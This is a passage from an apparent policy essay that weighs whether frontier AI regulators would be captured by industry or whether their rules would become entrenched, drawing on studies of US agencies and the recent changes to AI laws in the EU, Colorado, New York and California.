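A few cases could be exceptions, so the life cycle theory needs a broader test. Weingast tested it on five areas of American regulation: consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He reasoned that an agency spends more when it serves a scattered public than when it serves an organised industry, so its budget should show which one Congress intended it to serve. He compared the life cycle theory with two others. In the first, industry designs the agency for its own benefit from the start. In the second, his own "political cycles" model, an agency turns towards industry when voters lose interest and back towards the public when they regain it.

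Weingast's model fitted the budgets best in every area except food and drugs, where none of the theories fitted. He rightly called the results tentative. His budget figures covered three years for consumer products, five for workplace safety, and at most thirteen for any area. These records are too short to test a theory about change over decades, and budgets are at best indirect evidence of who benefits.

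His other objection, which does not depend on the budgets, is that the life cycle runs only one way, yet some agencies have recovered. In 1969, Ralph Nader's researchers and the American Bar Association both described the Federal Trade Commission as feeble, but during the 1970s it became so aggressive towards business that Congress cut back its powers in 1980. Weingast also warned researchers against reading too much into a single period. The ICC's generous treatment of railroads in the 1930s would fit either an agency that had drifted or one that industry had designed, so only its whole history can separate the two.

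The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the second premise. Agencies are at risk of capture when the public stops paying attention, which often happens as they age, but age alone doesn't cause it.

### Jobs in the industry

Drift might also happen through the revolving door, the movement of officials into jobs with the firms they used to regulate. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied it at the US Patent and Trademark Office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). From the office's records of decisions on patent applications, they identified examiners who later worked for private firms that dealt with the office. They asked whether those examiners had been more generous to their future employers than one would expect from their other decisions and from how other examiners treated the same firms.

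Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to firms that later hired them, depending on the comparison. If an examiner would normally grant 60 applications out of 100, that means 66 to 72 for a future employer. Three findings count against the explanation that examiners simply went to work for firms with good applications. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting, and other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the patents were worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann call their results suggestive of capture.

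The study doesn't show that capture grows over time, though. An examiner who hopes for a job could be lenient whether the agency is new or old. The problem would grow only if more officials came to expect such jobs, or if the jobs became more valuable. Examiners also make many routine decisions that few people notice, whereas a decision to hold back a major AI model would involve senior officials and make the news.

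The prospect of a private-sector job can make officials tougher. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. The results were broadly consistent with the idea that lawyers who want private jobs enforce the law vigorously to show their skill. An AI company might similarly want to hire the official who found the most flaws in its models. The revolving door's effect on an AI regulator would depend on whether companies hire officials for their competence or in return for favours.

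### How frontier AI scores

These cases and the theory behind them suggest that four conditions make capture more likely: the industry knows far more than the agency, the agency regulates only a few firms, staff move between the agency and those firms, and the public pays little attention.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that the field of AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition emphasises rules that companies can exploit, whereas the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that companies would keep rules weak, distort their priorities or prevent them altogether. A summary on Longterm Wiki gives three reasons for Metcalf's conclusion, which are that the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most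 of the power. Complexity and concentration correspond to two of the four conditions. High stakes could make capture more or less likely, because they make it more profitable to influence a regulator but also make people more likely to watch.

The expertise gap is wide in frontier AI. Developers know how they trained a model and what their tests found, and officials have to ask them. Nine of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named "information management" as a channel of industry influence. However, governments can narrow the gap. Dean Ball, a critic of central regulation whose case is discussed below, concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired able experts. He also points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work. An agency that runs its own tests may therefore find a danger before the company knows about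 it and can conceal it.

The small number of firms also raises the risk of capture, because a handful of companies can coordinate easily, for the reasons Olson gave. But a small industry is also easier to supervise than one like American trucking in 1935, where watching every firm would have taken far more officials. Ball notes that the government can keep track of frontier developers without a massive increase in its capacity because there are so few of them.

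Staff probably move often between regulators and AI companies too, though there is less evidence for this. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the companies can usually pay them more than a government can. The revolving door was not among the six channels that experts in Wei and colleagues' study named most often. This is only weakly reassuring, because in 2024 few governments had an AI regulator whose staff could leave for industry.

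Frontier AI does much better on public attention. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. A company that wanted to weaken a safety rule would have to do it in front of a worried public. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily follow an agency's technical standards, and the details of a testing rule might still escape their notice.

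Frontier AI clearly meets two of the four conditions, probably meets a third, and for now barely meets the fourth. The first three would be present on an agency's first day, so they are more a reason to expect industry influence from the start, when legislators write the law, than to expect the agency to drift toward industry over time. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found plenty of early influence. In 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, it counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Articles about contested negotiations are bound to mention lobbying, so the count does not show that influence is growing or that it made any rule worse.

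Public attention is the condition most likely to change. If an AI agency prevented disasters, people might conclude there had been nothing to fear, much as shippers lost interest once the Interstate Commerce Commission had dealt with the worst railroad rates. A successful agency would then be more exposed to capture than one whose failures kept it in the news. AI may hold the public's interest longer than freight rates did, because the models keep changing and affect more parts of life. Nobody can know in advance how long public attention will last, but it is a better guide to the risk of capture than the agency's age.

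### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes regulatory capture using public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials, voters and lobbyists as people who follow their own incentives. He accepts that regulators in a technical field find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee. But he thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he is at least as concerned that people whom AI might replace could try to control the regulator.

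Schools, universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies all stand to lose business or jobs to AI, and they include some of the most powerful lobbies in America. Ball argues that a central regulator with broad authority over AI would give them a "legal chokepoint". Instead of fighting AI separately in each field, they could all ask the same agency to slow the technology down or make it less useful. Lawyers could, for example, ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal work a model produces. Ball accepts that these groups may lobby for their interests, but he thinks weighing those interests against cheaper services for everyone is a political choice that legislators should make openly, not leave to a body meant to be technical.

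He also has practical objections. An AI regulator would have to use AI, but government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress might also underfund the regulator. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks the money and computer systems it needs, even though both parties have frequently supported the controls. And companies would hesitate to share sensitive safety information if they feared that this regulator, or another one, might use it against them.

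Ball still supports oversight. In this paper he argues that rules on the use of AI, which he had earlier preferred to rules on models, are not enough. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next one. He wants competing private bodies, supervised by government, to oversee the companies that build frontier models.

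The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission offers some support for his chokepoint argument. The Commission gave the railroads a way to hold back trucking, and they got the trucking law they wanted although farmers, shippers and most truckers opposed it. However, the railroads had dealt with the Commission daily for decades as the industry it regulated. Teachers and lawyers would be outsiders at an AI agency, facing AI companies that dealt with it all the time.

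Having more interest groups could also make capture either less or more of a problem. Stigler expected agencies that deal with many industries to be harder to capture than those that deal with one. A hospital chain might want AI to read its scans while radiologists want to restrict it, and the companies selling the software would side with the hospital. If the groups block one another, officials may have more freedom to follow the public interest. But officials might instead give each group something, leaving the agency with a long list of restrictions that no single lobby could have won.

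Ball's example weakens the case that a central regulator would create this danger. He illustrates a rule requiring licensed professionals to review AI output with a bill in the Nevada Senate. Professional groups can already lobby state legislatures, and many American professions have state licensing boards on which their members sit. The harm to weigh against a federal AI agency is the influence it would add to what these groups already have. Ball acknowledges that such risks probably come with any regulation of almost any technology, though he thinks a central regulator makes them worse.

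How much worse this gets depends on the agency's powers. An office that could attach any condition to the release of a model would be very useful to a threatened profession. An office that could only test models for skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons would be much less useful, though Ball's earlier story about California shows how officials might use even narrow powers as leverage. A law that only required developers to publish a safety plan would be of almost no use to a teachers' union.

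## Why regulations are seldom re-examined, and how AI rules have fared

The argument's first premise is that officials seldom re-examine a rule once they have made it, so the rule stays in force after its reasons have weakened. Even people who favour regulating AI accept something like this. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

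AI laws, however, have changed often, and legislators delayed or rewrote several before they took effect. The claim that rules are seldom re-examined needs a separate test from the claim that they seldom change, since a government can change a rule without examining it.

### Why rules last

One reason regulations are seldom re-examined is that officials are more likely to be blamed for dropping a rule than for keeping it. Suppose an agency makes developers test their models for skill at cyberattacks, and better defences later make the test pointless. If an official drops the test and a model then helps someone shut down a hospital, she will be blamed. If she keeps the test and it delays a useful model by a month, hardly anyone will blame her, just as few patients notice when the Food and Drug Administration delays a good drug. The newsletter writer chandsooran calls this a ratchet, in which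 regulation mostly increases because rule makers bear none of the burden of their rules, while jobs and habits form around them.

Repeal also faces the same hurdles as enactment. A federal law that passed the Senate with 60 votes can lose 19 of them and still survive, because the remaining 41 supporters can block a repeal bill. Similarly, an agency must give reasons for rescinding a rule much as it must for making one, as the Supreme Court held in 1983 in a case that the insurer State Farm brought over car seat restraints. Dickinson adds that agencies respond to these burdens by relying on guidance documents and informal enforcement. The formal rules then become outdated, while the policy that agencies actually follow changes less visibly.

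Firms that have paid to comply may defend a rule they once opposed. In 2018 the main association of American electricity companies, with several allies, asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its limits on mercury from power stations, which the agency was reconsidering. The industry had spent more than $18 billion on compliance. Repeal would not have returned that money, and might have made it harder for the companies to recover it from their customers. An AI developer that had built a large testing department could likewise defend a testing requirement, particularly if repeal would spare a new rival the expense.

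Finally, reviewing old rules takes staff away from new problems, and a review that ends with keeping the rule gives politicians nothing to announce.

### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock described a further obstacle in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). His main example was the taxi licence.

Suppose a city issues 10,000 taxi licences and then stops, although its population keeps growing. Taxis become scarce, fares rise, and each licence brings its owner an extra $20,000 a year. The first owners, who paid almost nothing, do very well. But when they sell, the buyer has to pay for all the future income, which at an interest rate of 5 percent is worth $20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000. The buyer therefore earns only the 5 percent she could have earned elsewhere.

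At this point hardly anyone profits from the limit. The gain went to the first owners, who may have retired, while passengers still pay high fares. Yet if the city lifts the limit, each of the 10,000 present owners loses $400,000, or $4 billion in total. Passengers would gain more than the owners lose. If the limit costs them $250 million a year, counting the trips they don't take, ending it is worth $5 billion to them. But by Olson's logic, only the owners will organise. Many of them also have a fair complaint, since they bought a licence that the city had made valuable.

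New York followed this pattern closely. The city sold its taxi licences, called medallions, for $10 in 1937, and by 2014 some had sold for more than $1 million. Uber and Lyft, rather than legislators, opened the market by going around the limit on medallions. The price of a medallion fell by more than three-quarters, and drivers who had borrowed to buy one faced ruin. In 2021 the city agreed to help reduce their debts.

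Tullock concluded that governments should be very careful not to create such privileges, since ending them is so painful. That advice applies to some AI rules much more than others. If a government issued a limited number of licences to train frontier models, investors would pay more for a company that held one and would lose money if the limit ended. A duty to publish a safety plan creates nothing that anyone can sell. Mandatory third-party audits fall in between, because developers might welcome their repeal but audit firms would have built a business on them.

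### How often American agencies look back

In 1980, Congress tried to make agencies re-examine their rules. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a federal agency to review, within ten years, any rule with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. The agency must consider whether the rule is still necessary, what complaints it has received, whether the rule overlaps with others, and how much technology has changed.

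Agencies do review their rules, but the reviews required by law seldom change much. A 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined nine agencies that listed more than 1,300 reviews completed or under way between 2001 and 2006. Mandatory reviews most often ended with no change to the rule, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Some of the unchanged rules were probably sound. Agencies may also choose to review rules they already want to change, which would make voluntary reviews look more productive than they were.

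Section 610 would probably not require review of a rule for frontier AI, because a rule that covers only a handful of the world's richest companies does not directly affect many small ones.

In January 2021, the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that 85 percent of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. Its staff had searched the regulations with AI software, and they also found nearly 300 broken references and more than 50 requirements to submit three or four paper copies of documents. The department responded with the SUNSET rule ("Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely"), under which most of its regulations would have expired unless officials reviewed them on schedule.

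The count is weak evidence because the department counted edits, not reviews. An official might read a thirty-year-old rule, find it sensible and leave it alone. The broken references are stronger evidence, since anyone who had read those passages carefully would have fixed them. The department's rule requiring reviews never took effect. A California county and several health and environmental groups sued in March 2021, and the department, by then under the Biden administration, postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022. Officials said that reviewing thousands of regulations would pull staff away from other work and that useful regulations might lapse by accident.

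### What old rules cost

*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, by the economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, gives the best-known estimate of what accumulated rules cost. It appeared as a working paper in 2016 and in a journal in 2020.

1. They measured regulation by counting restrictive words and phrases, such as "shall", "must" and "may not", in the US code of federal regulations. Software estimated which industry each passage concerned.
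2. They combined these counts with data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, and estimated how firms' investment responded as restrictions piled up. Their model treats investment in better products as the source of growth, so anything that diverts it lowers growth in later years too.
3. They used the model to calculate how the economy would have grown if the number of restrictions had stayed at its 1980 level.

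They concluded that new restrictions had slowed growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy of 2012 would otherwise have been about a quarter larger, a difference of roughly $4 trillion, or $13,000 for every American.

We have good reason to doubt the figure. A word count gives a rule about the size of a label the same weight as a ban on a chemical. National output leaves out much of what rules are for, such as cleaner air and fewer accidents. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, economists who were open to blaming regulation, used the same word counts in a 2018 article and found that the counts did not explain why Americans were starting fewer businesses. If regulation were harming growth so much, one might expect the harm to show in the number of new businesses.

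Even if the estimate is correct, it is also weak evidence about rule entrenchment, because it covers every restriction added since 1980, including those that are as justified as ever. To measure the cost of outdated rules alone, a researcher would have to separate them from the rest, which can't be done by counting words.

### Repeals that did happen

Entrenchment has limits, as the deregulation of airlines and trucking showed. Trucking is the more striking case because it had a version of Tullock's trap. Trucking companies needed operating certificates from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and a newcomer often had to buy one from an existing firm. When Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980, the certificates lost nearly all their value, and accounting standard-setters told firms to write them off. The trucking companies and the Teamsters union opposed the law but failed to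 stop it. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk credited deregulation to economists who had agreed for years that the old rules were harmful, and to politicians from both parties who saw an advantage in taking up the cause.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, regard the deregulation that began under President Carter as at best an overcorrection, because many of the industries later consolidated into oligopolies. They may be right about some of those industries. But Congress did repeal major rules that powerful firms wanted to keep, which is enough for the first premise.

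Repeal was slow in these cases, and it can require a crisis. According to chandsooran, a private company in India before 1991 might have to satisfy up to 80 government agencies before it could produce something. The government dismantled much of this system only when it was running out of foreign currency and needed help from the International Monetary Fund.

American presidents have also tried to speed up the review of old rules. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to identify two rules for repeal for each new one, and in January 2025 he raised the number to ten. Such orders make agencies search their old rules, but they reward officials for the number of rules removed. An agency can therefore meet its target by repealing the easiest rules and never reach the most harmful ones. Agencies must also justify each repeal. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity tracked court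 challenges to agency actions in Trump's first term, and the agencies lost most of them.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a recent agency rule by simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature. It overturned sixteen agency actions this way in 2017 and 2018. Congress generally cannot use the act against older rules because the time limit has passed. American law therefore makes a regulation easiest to undo when it is new and there is the least evidence about its effects.

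### The American order of 2023

AI rules have also been easy to undo. The first major American one was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Among many other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

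The Republican party had promised in its 2024 platform to revoke the order, which it called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. Some technology investors had also campaigned against the order. No published evaluation of the reporting requirement preceded the decision. Three days after the revocation, a second order required officials to review all agency actions taken under the first and identify which to suspend or rescind.

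A president can revoke an executive order alone, so none of the voting obstacles applied. The same ease explains why policy has kept shifting since. The administration that revoked mandatory reporting set up a voluntary review of new models in June 2026. That month, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less stable and less accountable than a statute.

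### Europe's Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to change, since the Commission has to propose an amendment and both the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have to agree. Even so, the first amendments took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, negotiators settled the text in May 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July. The original Act had entered into force just under two years earlier, on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

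The main change was a delay. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect, but will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legislators also tightened parts of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

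Pressure for the Omnibus came from several directions. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it to EU leaders' call to simplify legislation, which has produced ten such packages since February 2025. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that observers also saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the result a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and argues that it emboldens industry lobbying.

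There was some evidence for a delay. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow had fallen behind, and it would have been awkward to enforce duties that nobody had yet spelled out. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as partly a response to "acknowledged implementation challenges". This was evidence that companies and officials weren't ready, but nobody could have evidence about whether the high-risk duties did more good than harm, because they had never applied.

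Critics also object to the procedure. ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, complains in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission made substantive changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. The European Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three other fast-tracked proposals, on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling, partly because the Commission had not justified treating them as urgent. That finding did not cover the AI Omnibus, but ECNL's complaint is similar.

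As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also adjust the computing threshold for models with systemic risk without new legislation. But legislators revised the Act three years before its first full evaluation was due.

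The high-risk duties mostly concern how organisations use AI. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026.

### Colorado

Colorado's law has the best-documented history of any AI rule, though it is not a frontier AI law either. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about things such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers and many of the businesses using these systems would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the risks regularly, and make detailed disclosures.

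Ten days before Governor Polis signed the law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto it, saying that legislators had rushed the bill without studying its effects. Less than four weeks after the signing, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's own sponsor published a letter promising to revise the law. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) wrote that businesses feared prohibitive costs, and they proposed a narrower definition of AI and fewer disclosures in advance. In testimony on Senate Bill 25-318, Attorney General Weiser (2025) later made much the same criticism as the Chamber, saying that the original bill had moved quickly and would have benefited from more time for reflection.

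Changing it still took two years.

- **May 2025.** A revision bill failed in committee. Leading Democrats asked for a delay until January 2027, according to The Denver Gazette, but did not get one.
- **August 2025.** The legislature met in special session. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis that Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, cites. Legislators came close to a deal, but it collapsed over how far developers should be liable for discrimination. They moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 and went home.
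- **April 2026.** Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined in. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the challenge was pending.
- **May 2026.** The legislature replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, less than two weeks after the bill appeared. It starts on 1 January 2027.

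By the end of the 2025 session, Colorado's AI law had survived four rival bills and heavy lobbying with only a delay, and Simon argued that it had proved "remarkably difficult to undo". Nine months later, legislators had undone most of it. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that the new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, and to explain an unfavourable one. People can still ask for a human to review the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

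Industry got much of what it had asked for. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), a presentation for the Colorado Technology Association and two other business groups, requested narrower definitions, a chance to fix violations before facing penalties, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and a right for consumers to report concerns to the attorney general instead of a right of appeal. The groups got the first three in some form but not the last. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original law and its replacement, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). He also cited the change of direction in Washington.

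It is harder to say whether this was capture. Industry plainly influenced the outcome, and the task force that drafted the replacement did some of its work in private. But consumer and labour groups also took part in the compromise or welcomed it, and Carpenter and Moss would want proof that the public lost. Nobody has that proof. The original law never applied, so neither side could point to people it had protected or businesses it had harmed. The figures that circulated were forecasts. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, for example, reports estimates that the law would cost the state $2.5 million to $6 million a year.

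The new law does little to help legislators learn from experience. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the attorney general must report every January from 2028 on how many cases he has brought and how often he has given companies time to fix a violation. This duty is in the same subsection as the clause that gives companies 60 days to fix violations, so both expire on 1 January 2030, and legislators will receive only two reports. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Governor Polis signed another bill the same day that requires state agencies to review their own rules every five years. That requirement covers any rules the attorney general writes under the AI law, but the legislature doesn't have to review the law itself.

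### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act targets frontier developers. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators agree to amend it, a common practice in New York. They passed the amendments in early 2026, about nine months after the original vote.

Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and Hochul wanted a text closer to California's SB 53, which had become law in September 2025. The amendments removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Consistency with California is a reasonable aim, since it spares companies from meeting two sets of rules. But SB 53 had not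 yet come into force when Hochul reached her agreement with the legislators, so New York was copying a law whose effects were not yet known.

California is the exception in two ways. First, a group of academics studied frontier models before legislators settled the final text of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the group for advice, and its June 2025 report helped shape SB 53. Second, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, from 1 January 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. This could stop the coverage threshold, which depends on computing power and revenue, from going out of date.

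The duty is narrow, however. The department can only make recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore. Its annual assessment concerns whom the law should cover, so the department could recommend a better threshold without examining whether the safety plans that companies publish make anyone safer. Another state office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. These would help answer that question, but the law does not require anyone to use them for that purpose.

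### Changed without being examined

The AI record counts against the claim that rules stay in force. Politicians revoked, delayed or rewrote the US executive order, the high-risk part of the EU's AI Act, and the Colorado and New York laws within about two years of adopting them. Most of the changes reduced regulation, the opposite of what a ratchet would produce.

The record of AI rules so far doesn't refute the claim that older rules are seldom re-examined, because entrenchment had barely begun. In Colorado, no agency had built a staff around the law, and few companies had finished paying to comply with it. No official could be blamed for ending a protection that nobody had yet received. The same was true of the EU's high-risk duties. An AI law that survives its first few years might become as hard to remove as any other law, but none is old enough for us to know.

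The claim that officials seldom re-examine their rules holds up better. Legislators in Brussels and Denver debated their laws at length, but no evaluation of a rule's effects led to any of these changes. Each resulted from an election, a lawsuit, a missed deadline or a campaign by the companies the rule covered. This fits the suggestion at the start that a rule gets attention only when an organised interest wants it changed.

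The problem is therefore closer to instability than to entrenchment, and instability can be worse. Suppose a testing rule for frontier models is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule brings the public $200 million a year, and a bad one costs the public $100 million a year. Two years of experience would show which it is. The average results over ten years, ignoring interest, are as follows.

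| What happens after two years | If the rule is good | If the rule is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks, and the rule stays | $2,000 million | −$1,000 million | $500 million |
| Pressure ends the rule whatever its effects | $400 million | −$200 million | $100 million |
| Officials check, and keep only a good rule | $2,000 million | −$200 million | $900 million |

In this example, leaving the rule in place is better than repealing it under pressure, because the rule is worth having on average. If a bad rule cost $300 million a year instead, the average would be −$500 million with the rule left in place and −$100 million with repeal under pressure, so repeal would be better. Checking the evidence gives the best result in both cases. A real legislature would also have to count the cost of checking and the money companies waste preparing for rules that never take effect.

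If politicians can easily undo AI rules, a mistaken rule will do less harm over its life, and the fourth premise of the argument against regulation becomes harder to defend. But a sound rule may not last long enough to do much good. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the idea that a government gets only one chance to regulate AI, and consider revision a necessary part of regulating anything that keeps changing. The EU and Colorado show that governments can get a second chance, but neither is yet an example of a government using one to act on what it has learned.

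The risk of entrenchment also depends on the kind of rule. By Olson's logic, companies are more likely to get disclosure duties weakened than to let them outlast their purpose. A licensing regime would give its licence holders and staff reasons to protect it. The first premise is therefore most persuasive against licensing, although the rules in force are mostly about disclosure.

### Regulatory debt

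Old laws can also go unrevised when a government makes no new rules at all. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones suited to a new technology. They borrow the idea from software, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline create "technical debt" by making each later change to the code more work.

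Ramzanali and Lenhart's main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a code for computerised records that would ban secret databases and let people see and correct their own files. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrower laws in response to particular scandals. After a reporter obtained the video rental history of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork, Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers little beyond video rental records. From the mid-1990s the Federal Trade Commission filled some of the gap using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. AI companies now train their models on data that these laws barely cover. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data. They argue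 that rules for a few frontier developers, though perhaps necessary, would be another piecemeal measure.

If legislatures rarely return to old laws, then declining to regulate AI leaves it under laws that nobody has re-examined either. The objection to stale rules applies to those laws too. Existing law also has gaps because Congress never passed certain laws, such as a general privacy law for business, but those gaps reflect a failure to make rules rather than entrenchment.

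Dickinson could reply that the example supports him, because the laws that aged worst were the ones Congress wrote for a particular technology. The broad 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive practices could still be applied to the internet. He would expect a statute about frontier models to age like the 1988 law on video rentals. That law became awkward once people watched films online, and in early 2013, after lobbying by Netflix, Congress amended it to make it easier for customers to consent to sharing what they watched.

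## Whether frontier AI rules would shut out smaller developers

Netflix could afford to lobby Congress until lawmakers changed the video rental law to suit it better. Smaller companies can seldom afford to lobby, and they may also struggle to pay for compliance, because part of the cost is the same for a company of any size. A rule can therefore protect incumbents even if the people who write it are honest and update it regularly.

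Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year for lawyers, testing staff and an auditor. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue pays 0.02 percent of it. One with $50 million pays 20 percent, which may be more than its profit. The smaller developer has to raise its prices, cut its research or close. The larger one may gain if a rival closes. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep out newcomers, but a rule can have this effect even if no one sought it.

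Some of the damage would be hard to see. A Cato Institute paper on state and local AI laws emphasises opportunity cost, which in the long run means the products and companies that never appear because of a rule. A count of closures would miss a start-up that investors declined to fund. Because such companies are hard to count, it is also easy to exaggerate how many there are.

If the rule exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the $50 billion company still pays 0.02 percent, but the $50 million company pays nothing. The heaviest burden falls on a company just over the threshold, which pays $10 million out of $500 million. That is 2 percent of its revenue, compared with a worst case of 20 percent or more without the exemption.

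A revenue threshold also gives a company just below it a reason not to grow. If a developer with $500 million in revenue keeps ten cents of each additional dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to cover the $10 million cost of complying. Until then, it makes less money than if it had stayed just below the threshold. It might hold back sales, split itself in two, or sell itself to a larger company that already pays the cost. Something similar happens in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. In a 2016 study, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size.

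A successful AI developer would probably keep growing even if that took it past a law's revenue threshold. If its sales double every year, it gets from $500 million to $600 million in about three months. The law can also make it pointless to split a company to stay under the threshold. Under California's SB 53, the state adds together the revenue of companies under common control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that crosses the threshold in October has until January to prepare.

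### Which developers the laws cover

The EU and the three American states with frontier laws all decide which developers to cover based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The states also use revenue.

| Law | Training computation | Developer's yearly revenue | Main duties above the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
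| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | $500 million | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a model above its computation threshold is among the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the presumption is wrong for that model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one of the most capable. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps to identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter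 duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models that used that much computation and another 126 that might have.

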